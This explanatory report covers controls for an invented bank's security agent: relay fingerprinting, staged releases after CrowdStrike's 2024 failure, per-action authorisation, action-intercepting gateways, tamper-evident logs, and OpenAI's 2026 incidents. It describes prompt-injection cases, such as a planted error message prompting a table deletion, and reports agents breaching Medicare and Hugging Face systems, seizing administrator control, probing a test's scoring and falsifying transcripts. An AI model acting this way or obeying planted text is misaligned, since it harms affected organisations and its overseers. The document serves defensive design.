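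Later work has made some substitutions much easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for auditing relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. The method involves repeatedly prompting a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Different models tend to favour different options, so the answers help identify which model is running.

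Suppose a trusted copy returns the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, while the relay returns it in 15 of 50. If both used the same model, the best estimate of its rate would be 615 in 1,050, and the relay would be expected to return 7 about 29 times. A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from expectation, gives a p-value of about 0.00003, the probability of a gap at least this large if the underlying rates were the same.

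The method combines the p-values from five questions in a way that gives strong evidence extra weight. It first raises any value below 0.0001 to 0.0001. If one question gave 0.0001 and the other four each gave an unremarkable 0.5, the combined p-value would be about 0.0005, still strong evidence of a difference. A simple average would be about 0.4, too high to indicate one.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one model for another among 16 models. Each audit asked five questions 50 times each and compared the 250 answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source. In a closer study of four models, audits of this size reached the correct decision more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 each. In simulations where only some answers came from a substitute, the method also estimated their share. When half the answers were substituted, the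 typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200.

These results do not overturn the earlier findings on quantisation, because the 240 pairs involved different named models, not quantised copies of the same model. The simulations of partial substitution also assumed that the relay treated every request alike, but Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a relay could recognise the audit questions and route them to the genuine model. A request to pick a colour would stand out among the invented bank's security alerts.

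The method can also reject a service when its model has not changed. The researchers altered settings and hidden instructions while keeping the same model, and even minor changes often triggered rejection for some models. Some larger changes went undetected. A rejection therefore means the service behaves differently, and the bank must still find out why.

The bank could store a fingerprint of its agent's model on the day it tests the model, then repeat the audit daily. This would cost about $18 a year at the highest reported price. A 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so the bank might use a stricter threshold. Replaying old security alerts would be closer to the agent's work and harder for a supplier to recognise as an audit, but it would cost more and the answers would be harder to compare.

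### CrowdStrike's failed update of July 2024

An update can harm an organisation that knows exactly who released it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) confirms that the company released the update as part of regular operations. More than 8 million Windows systems entered reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

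The update contained new detection settings for software already on the computers. In February CrowdStrike had introduced a template for detecting attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs communicate. SC Media UK reports that the template defined 21 input fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the same mismatch as the sensor expecting 20 fields and the update providing 21.

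The mismatch stayed hidden for months because earlier updates accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never had to read it. The July update required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a twenty-first value, past the end of its list in memory, and crashed. The sensor ran deep inside Windows, so the whole computer crashed with it.

CrowdStrike checked updates before release with a program called the Content Validator. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the failure partly to a logic error in this program, which approved the update because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would receive all 21 values. The sensor also lacked a check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, and CrowdStrike's tests had not covered a specific requirement in the last field.

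CrowdStrike did not release this kind of content in stages, so the fault reached a huge number of computers before anyone could stop it. The company withdrew the update, but many computers kept crashing before they could receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online by July 29. CrowdStrike later added staged deployment and gave customers more control over when they receive such content.

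A signature check would have confirmed that the update came from CrowdStrike, but it could not have found the missing value, because the files were the ones the company intended to release. Sending the update to a small group of computers first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

The same kind of mismatch could be harder to notice in a machine-learning model. Suppose a new version of the invented bank's classifier expects a measurement of how compressed a file is, but the bank's software doesn't supply one. The program might substitute zero and keep running. Compressed malware might then receive lower scores, and the bank would see only a drop in alerts, which it might mistake for an improvement.

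### Releasing a new classifier at the invented bank

The bank can use a release procedure that checks for both crashes and silent errors. The numbers below are invented and continue the earlier example, now for a bank with 10,000 staff laptops that examines 200,000 files a day, about 20 of them malicious.

1. **Signature check.** The bank verifies the vendor's signature and every file hash. It confirms that the bank's software supplies each input the new version expects.
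2. **Test on local data.** Testers run the classifier on 2,000 malicious files from past incidents and 100,000 harmless programs from staff laptops. They require it to catch at least 95 percent of the malware and raise no more than 150 false alerts. They also choose the alert threshold again, since a score of 0.8 may mean something different in the new version.
3. **Running without authority.** For two weeks the new version scores the same live files as the old one, but its scores go only to a log. Analysts examine cases in which the two disagree.
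4. **Staged release.** The new version takes over on 100 laptops for a day, then on 1,000 for a week, and finally on the rest. The first group includes laptops from every department, because payments staff and software developers run different programs.
5. **Rollback.** The bank returns to the previous approved version if a laptop crashes because of the new one or if false alerts double. It keeps the old files and settings ready and rehearses the change.

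A two-week live trial would cover about 2.8 million programs, enough to measure false alerts closely, but only about 280 of them would be malicious. In a sample that small, a fall in detection from 95 to 93 percent could easily be chance. The 2,000 stored malicious files in the local test would show such a fall more clearly, although old malware may not resemble the next attack.

The size of each stage also determines which changes the bank can detect. At one false alert per thousand files, 100 laptops would produce about two a day, too few to reveal a modest increase, so that stage mainly tests for crashes and gross errors. With 1,000 laptops, the bank would expect about 20 a day and would easily notice a rise to 40. A fall in alerts also needs investigation, because the classifier may be missing malware.

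Rollback must work even when the classifier fails. CrowdStrike's customers had difficulty recovering when a faulty component kept their computers from receiving the repair. The invented bank should therefore control versions through software separate from the classifier and keep a way to restore a laptop that cannot start normally. The loading software should accept an older version only if the register lists it as an approved fallback, so that an attacker cannot use rollback to install a weaker classifier.

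A slow release leaves staff exposed for longer to threats the new version would have caught. During an outbreak, the bank might cut the two-week trial to a few hours and shorten each stage. It would have less reason to skip the signature check or local test, because a computer can finish both quickly. An unchanged classifier can become less accurate as threats change, so approval at release cannot last indefinitely.

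The bank has less control over its agent's language model because the supplier decides when to change it. A contract could require a fixed version name and advance notice of replacements, so that the bank has time to test the new model on past alerts without giving it access to the gateway. The bank can't roll back to the old version once the supplier withdraws it, so if the replacement fails the bank's tests, analysts will have to investigate the alerts themselves until the bank finds another model.

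## Authorising each action in the Beyond Zero proposal

Even if the invented bank knows which agent is making a request and which model the agent uses, it still has to decide whether to allow the request. Many organisations decide once for a whole application, so anyone they let in can use most of its features. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes making a new decision for every action on every resource, whether a person or an agent is asking.

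Joseph Valente and Michal Zalewski wrote the paper, a May 2026 preprint, as security staff at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google announced its publication in the magazine *ACM Queue* in July. By September, InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) was describing both men as former Google employees.

### Why access to a whole application is too broad

The proposal builds on BeyondCorp, the zero-trust design Google published in 2014, which checks a person's identity and device before letting them into an application. Valente and Zalewski think BeyondCorp assumed that users are people, that they act at human speed and that the application is the right place to control access. Agents undermine all three assumptions.

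Suppose an employee can open 50,000 documents in her company's file store. She may read a few dozen a week, so her access to the rest does little harm while she is honest. An agent that inherits her permissions could read all 50,000 in an afternoon and combine what it finds. Valente and Zalewski call this inherited access "ambient authority" and note that it often exceeds what even the employee needs.

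The same problem arises within a single application. The agent only needs to isolate laptops, but the invented bank's laptop-management system can also erase them and install software on them. If the bank gave the agent access to the whole application, one planted instruction could make the agent erase laptops. NIST's zero-trust publication had already recommended placing checks close to the resource they protect. Beyond Zero moves the check to the individual file or command.

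A decision this fine-grained requires facts about the requester, the data and the current task. Google's design gathers these facts from staff records, project systems and logs, and uses AI to turn them into fixed attributes, such as "works on customers A, B and C". It does this in advance so that requesters don't have to wait while a model analyses an organisation chart.

Static policies then set a minimum level of protection, which Valente and Zalewski call the "floor". Above this floor, a "reasoning engine" assesses risk from recent behaviour. The system can allow a request, deny it or issue a challenge, which requires more evidence, such as a touch on a security key or a manager's approval. It can also impose a "containment", which withdraws some or all of the requester's access.

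### One agent's request for a confidential document

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the design with SalesGenie, an imaginary agent that may read sales reports. While working for an employee, it tries to query a strategic planning document in Google Drive:

1. Under BeyondCorp, the agent and the employee both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports, so the system allows the request.
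2. Beyond Zero looks up the employee's attributes. The employee works only on financial-services accounts in one region and has a raised risk score after recent attempts to reach unrelated data.
3. It looks up the document's attributes. The document has the highest sensitivity label because someone could use it for insider trading, and usually only the strategy and finance teams open it.
4. A policy requires a suitable work assignment for any document with that label. The employee has none, so the system issues two challenges.
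5. The employee must confirm that they intended the agent to make this request. The team that owns the document must then approve it.
6. A slower analysis examines the employee's recent activity. In the example it finds signs of an attempt to take data out of the company. The employee also fails the challenges, so the system withdraws their access.

A fixed rule stopped this request at the fourth step, and would also have stopped an employee with a spotless record but no suitable assignment. The dynamic risk check mattered at the sixth step, where it helped decide what to do about the employee. The first challenge could expose an agent steered by planted text, but a dishonest employee would simply confirm the request, so the second challenge, to the document's owners, is needed to stop them.

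The fixed rule still depended on a model, because Google's design uses AI to classify documents. If the model had given the planning document a lower label, the rule would not have applied, so even a predictable rule can produce the wrong result when a model supplies its inputs.

### The missing deployment figures

Valente and Zalewski report no measurements of attacks stopped, mistaken challenges or delays. Google's claim about results appears in *Going Beyond Zero*, where Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write that "early internal prototypes and deployments" show improved detection of access abuse and better protection of intellectual property. They give no figures and do not explain what they compared. According to InfoQ, Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, calls the paper aspirational and notes that Google has not built all the components. Google has promised more papers but has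 set no dates.

The rate of mistaken challenges would be especially useful to know. Valente and Zalewski mention thousands of decisions a second in one place and tens of millions in another. If the system wrongly challenged one request in a million, a thousand requests a second would produce about 86 needless challenges a day, and ten million a second would produce 864,000.

Other organisations would also need their software suppliers to cooperate, because a company can authorise individual actions only if the application lets it check them. InfoQ points out that many suppliers of online software would have to add this feature. The invented bank can put its gateway in front of the isolation command, but it could not control each search of its mail archive if the archive offered only all-or-nothing access.

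### The confused deputy

NIST's tenets for agent identity are already meant to prevent the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its valid authority. The idea dates from 1988, but agents make the problem worse because ordinary text can mislead them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can write to a database. The agent receives an error message claiming that a table is corrupted and recommending that the agent delete it because the system will recreate it. The agent follows the advice, and the command passes an identity check because the agent's credentials are valid and its permissions cover the deletion.

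When an analyst makes a request, the invented bank allows only actions that both the analyst and the agent may take. This rule does not help against text planted in an email. The attacker never logs in, so the bank has no second set of permissions to compare with the agent's.

Authorising each action gives the deputy less authority to misuse. The bank can also require something for an action that an attacker cannot produce by writing persuasive text, such as approval from an analyst who has logged in separately.

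### The case for fixed enforcement

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training can never guarantee that a model will keep commands and data apart. They reason that prompt injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and its documents together as text. Any label marking a passage as an instruction is also text, so an attacker can copy it. The model therefore has to judge a passage by its content, which the attacker controls. A second model that screens the first has the same weakness if it reads the same text.

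Database engineers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database would not run the data as a command. Bhattarai and Vu want a comparable boundary for agents, enforced by ordinary software.

In their design the agent can only propose an action from a finite list, with parameters of specified types. A rule-based checker then computes

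σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny.

The function σ contains no language model and always returns the same output for the same input. If it allows the action, another trusted program turns the proposal into a real command. If σ works correctly and every privileged action passes through it, nothing the model writes can make a denied action happen.

The design also labels information by sensitivity, so the agent cannot email confidential material unless a logged step first declassifies it. One component reads untrusted documents and can only make proposals. The component that carries out actions never receives the raw documents.

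Bhattarai and Vu claim that fixed boundaries are necessary for authorisation security, which means preventing forbidden actions. They do not think such boundaries are enough for overall safety, because a permitted action can still do harm.

The claim of necessity is convincing if an organisation needs a guarantee. Suppose an attacker sends 50 emails, and a model-based filter has an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. That is far too high for an action such as erasing a server, though the bank might accept some risk when the agent searches a single laptop's log. Bhattarai and Vu's proof is only a sketch, and it concerns whether a successful attack exists. It doesn't address how much work an attacker would need to find one.

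Beyond Zero proposes testable targets but reports no results. Its checker should let no forbidden action through, wrongly block fewer than 5 percent of legitimate actions, and typically decide in under 50 milliseconds.

Weng, Weng and colleagues did test a related design in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026). Staff sign a sequence of instructions in advance, and a fixed controller releases them one at a time. The controller accepts a tool call only if the call's details satisfy the current instruction. Attack success fell to nearly zero in tests that included AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The researchers judged performance on ordinary tasks acceptable.

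The Beyond Zero design excludes agents that explore tools freely. The invented bank's investigator is one of these, because its searches depend on what the alert reveals and nobody can sign a list of them beforehand. The bank could still use the method for a standard containment procedure whose steps it knows in advance.

Fixed enforcement can work perfectly and still fail to prevent harm. In one of Errico's examples, an agent is allowed to read customer records and to email business partners. It reads the records and then sends an email, and customer data leaves the company. A rule that tracks sensitive data could block the email, but Errico considers such tracking an open problem once a model has summarised or paraphrased the records. At the invented bank, a planted instruction could make the agent isolate the wrong laptop. If the laptop is an ordinary one, the gateway applies its rules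 correctly and allows the isolation, and an innocent employee loses the use of her computer.

### AARM and what each design trusts

Errico's AARM is an open specification for software that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. The compliance company Vanta donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. A working group is now developing it, according to the alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*. The alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, a paper open for public review until July, presents AARM as the enforcement part of a wider framework for governing agents.

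An AARM system can allow an action, deny it, modify it, pause it for human approval or defer it until more information is available. It bases this decision on the user's original request and what the agent has done since. Errico describes an agent asked to help prepare for a client meeting. It reads the client's emails, finds a mention of a competitor's prices, looks up the competitor and eventually opens confidential strategy documents. No attacker is involved, and each step seems reasonable given the one before. Errico calls this "intent drift".

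An ordinary program can sometimes check context without a model. One of Errico's sample rules blocks email to outside addresses if the agent has read personal data earlier in the session. A program can enforce this by recording which data the agent opened. Similarly, the gateway can enforce the invented bank's hourly limit by counting. Both decisions depend on circumstances, but anyone with the same records can reproduce them.

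Errico and, separately, Bhattarai and Vu specify which components their designs trust. Valente and Zalewski do not, so the trusted components in the first row below are inferred from how their system works.

| Proposal | What it trusts | What it does not trust | What a model may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Zero (Valente and Zalewski) | Company records, AI-prepared attributes, static policies and the reasoning engine | A requester merely because their credentials are valid | The sensitivity of data, the risk of a request and whether to withdraw access |
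| Deterministic boundaries (Bhattarai and Vu) | A small set of ordinary programs that check, label, execute and log actions | The language model and the documents it reads | Which action to propose |
| AARM (Errico) | The interception software, its policies, cryptographic keys and underlying infrastructure | The model, the agent's other software, its memory and everything it reads | Possibly how far the agent has strayed from its task |

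AARM treats tools and human approvers as only partly trusted, because a tool may be faulty and an attacker may deceive an approver. Errico reports no tests of how well an AARM system stops attacks. In August the software vendor Airia (2026) announced that its product conforms to the specification. The announcement shows some commercial interest, but a conforming product can still enforce a bad policy.

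### A policy for the bank's agent

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the vendor SuperAgentX, proposes a request format that the invented bank can use to write its policy. Each request has a principal (who is making it), an action, a resource and a context. For example, the principal could be the investigating agent, the action isolation, the resource laptop 4127, and the context an open alert and two other isolations in the past hour. A decision can also carry obligations, such as getting an analyst's approval or notifying the laptop's user.

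The gateway checks the following rules in order and applies the first one that matches. "Review" means the gateway holds the request until an analyst decides.

| The agent's request | Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change its own permissions, its limits or the records the gateway relies on | Deny | No exceptions |
| Do anything after the policy has expired | Deny | The policy lasts 30 days, or until the bank changes the agent's model if that comes sooner |
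| Isolate an ordinary staff laptop, within both caps | Allow | An alert is open, with at most 5 isolations in any 60 minutes and at most 20 laptops isolated at once without an analyst's review |
| Isolate an ordinary staff laptop, above either cap | Review | Approval covers one laptop for two minutes |
| Isolate a server or disable an account | Review | Approval covers one named server or account for two minutes |
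| Do anything else through the gateway | Deny | The bank must add a rule first |

The first rule must protect the information the gateway uses as well as its settings. If the agent could edit the bank's list of machines, it could relabel a payment server as an ordinary laptop and isolate it without asking for approval. Errico treats actions like these as forbidden in every context, so a planted message claiming the chief executive approved a change has no effect. Staff can still change the policy through a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

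The expiry date makes the agent's owner decide regularly whether the agent still needs this authority. Without one, a permission that the bank granted during an outbreak might last for years. The gateway should warn the owner a few days before the permission expires, or the bank could unexpectedly lose its automatic isolations.

The bank also has to decide what happens if no analyst responds. Errico recommends denying an action when the time for approval runs out. Denial is sensible when the action is deleting a database, but refusing to isolate an infected server leaves the attacker connected. The invented bank therefore passes an unanswered request to a second analyst after five minutes. It could also use AARM's option of modifying an action, and block only the server's connection to the suspicious address while it waits. The policy above would need a new rule to allow this.

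Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that good rules are hard to write and that no program can determine for every sequence of actions whether it is safe. They prefer conservative rules that sometimes block legitimate work. For a security team, that work can include defensive actions, so a bank has to consider, for each action, the harm that refusing it could cause.

### Why the hourly cap needs a total limit

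A cap of five isolations an hour permits 5 × 24 = 120 a day. Over the policy's 30 days, a faulty agent could isolate 3,600 of the bank's 10,000 laptops without exceeding the cap. An attacker could disrupt the bank in the same gradual way.

A daily limit of 20 would help, but the number of isolated laptops could still grow each day. If analysts were too busy to review any isolations for three days, the hourly cap alone would allow 360, and a daily limit of 20 would allow 60. The bank's rule would allow only 20, because it counts every isolated laptop awaiting review, however long ago the agent isolated it. The agent would reach that total in about three hours, and every further request would then go to an analyst.

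The bank's gateway counts isolations over any 60-minute period. If the count reset on the hour, the agent could isolate five laptops at 9:59 and five more at 10:01. The gateway also keeps one count for all copies of the agent, since ten copies with separate caps could isolate 50 laptops an hour.

An attacker might deliberately use up the cap by tricking the agent into isolating five harmless laptops, then attack a sixth. If the gateway refused every request above the cap, the agent could not isolate the sixth laptop. Sending that request to an analyst reduces this risk, although the attacker still gains the time the analyst takes to respond.

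A cap also treats all laptops alike. Isolating five receptionists' laptops may be a nuisance, while isolating five in the payments team shortly before a deadline could delay customers' transfers. The bank can exclude payments laptops from its definition of "ordinary", so isolating one always requires review.

### Permissions and judgement

These rules limit what the agent can reach, but they do not govern how it uses its permissions. One reader of NIST's August post correctly raised this objection about permissions in general. However, an organisation can turn some questions of judgement into conditions that a program can check.

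At first the invented bank's rule requires only that an alert is open, so a planted instruction in one alert could lead the agent to isolate a different laptop. The bank can tighten the rule by requiring that its malware classifier raised an alert on the same laptop within the past hour. The gateway gets this fact directly from the classifier, and nothing the agent writes can change it. A planted instruction would no longer be enough, because the attacker would also have to trigger the classifier on the chosen victim's laptop, perhaps by sending her a suspicious file.

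The tighter rule would also block some good decisions. If malware spreads to a laptop without triggering the classifier, the agent may be right to isolate the laptop. The bank can send such requests to an analyst, who can still approve the isolation, but this makes the response slower.

Permissions offer less protection when an agent wrongly does nothing. A gateway can refuse a request to isolate a laptop, but it cannot make a deceived agent request isolation instead of closing the alert. The bank can also require authorisation to close an alert, with an analyst reviewing the closure when the classifier's score is 0.9 or higher. The program on the loan officer's laptop scored 0.91, so an analyst would have reviewed her alert. If an attacker's program scored 0.85, the agent could still close the alert by mistake without review.

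An agent will always have to exercise some judgement, and how much it may exercise should depend on how easily someone can reverse its mistakes. The bank can allow the agent to isolate laptops because an analyst can reconnect one within minutes, so a mistake does little harm. Erasing a laptop might destroy work permanently, and a cap of five an hour would still let the agent wrongly erase five.

### When the risk check is itself a model

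The bank might add a model that scores the risk of each isolation request, much as Beyond Zero's reasoning engine does. It could detect unusual combinations that no rule covers, such as an isolation request during a payroll run after an odd series of log searches. Because Beyond Zero keeps a layer of static policies, a Hacker News critic quoted by InfoQ goes too far in objecting that "non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea." Whether such a model adds danger depends mainly on whether it can grant access or only restrict it.

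Suppose the bank automatically allows a request only if the fixed rules would allow it without review and the model also approves it. An attacker who completely controls the model still can't get a request through unless the rules would allow it, so the caps hold. If either approval is enough, the same attacker can get any request through by making the model approve it.

Beyond Zero's reasoning engine mostly adds restrictions. Valente and Zalewski also imagine it removing some, for example by letting people skip the security key touch when they log in at their usual time and place. AARM lets a system approve an action that its policy normally denies if the session shows that the user wanted it. Both ideas would save people trouble, but they would also help an attacker who could imitate normal behaviour or a genuine request. The invented bank lets its risk model change "allow" to "review",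 but never the reverse.

Even a model that can only restrict access may add less protection than its test results suggest. Suppose 5 percent of planted texts fool the agent and 10 percent fool the risk model when it is tested separately. If their failures were independent, only 0.5 percent of the texts would get past both. If every text that fooled the agent also fooled the risk model, 5 percent would get past both and the risk model would add nothing. The bank can make shared failures less likely by giving the risk model fixed fields, such as times, counts and device types, and withholding the email and the agent's summary.

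AARM's suggested measure of intent drift shows another difficulty. It uses a model to convert the original request and the proposed action into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates

distance = 1 − cosine(embedding of request, embedding of action).

The cosine is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings, so a large distance suggests that the agent has strayed. This might detect an agent that starts reading strategy documents while preparing for a routine meeting. It would be much less useful at the invented bank, where the agent is asked to investigate a malware alert and isolating a laptop is a natural response. Isolating the loan officer's laptop would score almost the same as isolating her colleague's, though only one would be right. Errico sets no universal threshold and advises each organisation to calibrate its own.

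A risk model that cannot grant access can still do damage by withdrawing it. Valente and Zalewski expect their system to decide the vast majority of containments without human review. An attacker who made the bank's analysts look suspicious might cause the system to lock them out just as the attack began. The bank would therefore have to cap the risk model's containments, as it caps the agent's isolations, and keep a few emergency accounts that the model cannot disable.

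## Tracing what agents did in OpenAI's incidents of 2026

The invented bank's gateway can check only the requests that reach it. If the agent acted through another route, someone would have to discover this in the bank's records soon enough to limit the damage.

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. The agents were being trained or tested, not used in a security product, and in the second incident OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its customers get. The incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the bank's agent would misbehave. The work that followed is still relevant to a bank, which would also need to notice an action, establish whose agent took it and tell the people affected.

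### The Medicare statistics portal

On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It copied statistics and internal files. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the statistics were totals with no personal information, and the government believes the agent accessed no personal data.

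OpenAI found the access on August 11 while reviewing what its models had done in training. It had no difficulty attributing the access because the evidence was in its own records. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a general address for reporting security flaws, which staff reportedly check once a day.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying the affected organisation. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI now says it will notify an affected organisation even if it has only partial information.

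KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon said this allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, though it is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the breach or from the alarm.

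OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 for earlier incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and by the hearing it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. In November the Australian government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents. Its statement set no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model is out of control, so companies cannot yet tell what would trigger the reporting requirement.

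### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, noticed the second incident before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security signals. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the system used or who was running it. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

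OpenAI gave its account in a technical report in August 2026. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal accounts, which nothing yet connected to the attack. Responders began stopping the cybersecurity test that had caused the activity.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded from these matches that its agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

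*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later, fuller reconstruction. The company says it recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside server and matched them with its own, which yielded about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only actions the company could recover.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the right test, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. Axios'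 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. The June alert is the most instructive because the monitoring tool detected the scan and responders correctly identified its source.

Since then OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and tool use to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action surfacing, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for. An outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does not settle whether the claim is correct, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside the review's scope.

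### What the bank should record

The hypothetical bank needs a record that lets an investigator reconstruct a decision without asking the agent. The record for isolating the loan officer's laptop might look like this.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Time and record number | 10:02:14 UTC, record 58201 |
| Agent version | Investigating agent 3.2, with the name on its certificate |
| Model version | The supplier's version name and the approved settings |
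| Person or task | Alert 881, with no analyst involved |
| Input sources | Log of laptop 4127 and one email, with a hash of each |
| Requested action | Isolate laptop 4127 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 14 of the policy, as the first isolation in 60 minutes |
| Result | The laptop-management system confirmed the isolation at 10:02:16 |

Input sources are easy to leave out of a log, but an investigator needs them after a prompt injection. If the agent isolates the wrong laptop, the investigator can use them to trace the action back to the email that contained the planted instruction. The result needs its own field because an approved command can still fail. Without that field, someone reading the log could assume an infected laptop had been isolated when it was still connected.

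Software outside the agent should write these records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified passages, all small, in about 7 percent of the agent transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records affected the logs its monitors use. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. The bank can avoid the problem by having the gateway record requests, decisions and results, while the log service and the mail archive record what the agent reads.

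The bank may still want to keep the agent's written reasoning. Hugging Face inferred from the attacker's actions that the agent was trying to steal test answers, but METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The bank can use the reasoning to decide where to look next, but should not treat it as proof of what the agent did.

### A log that reveals tampering

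NIST's identity tenets call for a record that shows tampering, and a hash chain is a common way to build one. The logging software computes a hash for each record from that record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is the hash stored with it, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first record uses an agreed starting value, h_0.

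Suppose an intruder changes record 58201 so that it names laptop 4172 instead of 4127. Anyone who recomputes the record's hash will get a different value from the stored one. If the intruder replaces the stored hash as well, the hash of record 58202 no longer matches, because it depends on the old value. To hide the change, the intruder would have to recompute every later hash in the log.

Someone with full control of the log could rewrite the chain in seconds. The bank therefore copies the newest hash every minute to a separate system with a different administrator. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the saved copy. The copy also reveals when an intruder has deleted the most recent records, which would otherwise leave a shorter but consistent chain. Only records written since the last copy, at most a minute's worth, could be changed without detection.

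A hash chain protects only the records written to it. If the agent takes four actions and the logging software records three, the three records still form a valid chain. A record that was false from the start also passes the check, because the chain preserves whatever text it receives.

### Comparing two logs

To find missing records, the bank needs a second log that the agent and the gateway do not write. The laptop-management system keeps one, listing every command it carries out. Let G be the set of completed isolations in the gateway's log and T the set in the laptop-management system's log. The bank looks for two differences:

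- T − G contains isolations that happened without a gateway record.
- G − T contains isolations that the gateway recorded but the laptop-management system did not.

A program can run this comparison every five minutes, matching records by the request number that the gateway attaches to each command and both systems record. Matching on time alone would be unreliable, because clocks differ and two isolations may happen in the same second.

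| Gateway's log | Laptop-management log | What the bank should suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Request 301, isolate laptop 4127 | Request 301, isolate laptop 4127 | Nothing |
| Request 302, isolate laptop 2210 | No entry | The command failed, and the laptop may still be connected |
| No entry | Isolate laptop 3006, no request number | Someone bypassed the gateway, or the gateway failed to record the action |
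| Request 303, isolate laptop 1518 | Request 303, erase laptop 1518 | A fault or an attack between the two systems |

The comparison should cover every command in the laptop-management log, whatever name appears beside it. If an agent had stolen an analyst's password, its commands would appear under her name, and a search for the agent's name would miss them. Since only the gateway may isolate laptops at this bank, any isolation without a gateway record is suspicious.

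When workloads share a credential, it doesn't identify which of them acted, which makes it harder to work out who was responsible. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for an internal service until the company began removing it in July.

Tracing which files an agent read is harder than tracing which laptops it isolated, because reading a file changes nothing that a user would notice. The bank can compare the agent's searches with the mail archive's access log, if the archive keeps one. For systems outside the bank, it can compare the agent's recorded connections with the bank's firewall log. It would then have to contact the other organisation, as OpenAI eventually did with Services Australia, because only that organisation can check what happened on its own system. These comparisons would not reveal an action that is missing from every log.

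### Alert thresholds and the authority to suspend

A single isolation without a gateway record should raise an alarm at the bank, because it should never happen. Other signs, such as denied requests, need a threshold. The gateway will sometimes deny the agent's requests during ordinary work, for example when the agent asks for an action that no rule covers.

Suppose this happens twice a day on average, and the denials are independent of one another. The number in a day then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a fixed period. An alarm set at five denials would go off by chance on about 5 percent of days, or 19 times a year. An alarm set at eight would go off by chance about once every two and a half years, but it would miss an agent that made only six forbidden requests. In practice, denials come in clusters because an agent may retry the same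 request, so the bank should count repeated attempts at one action separately.

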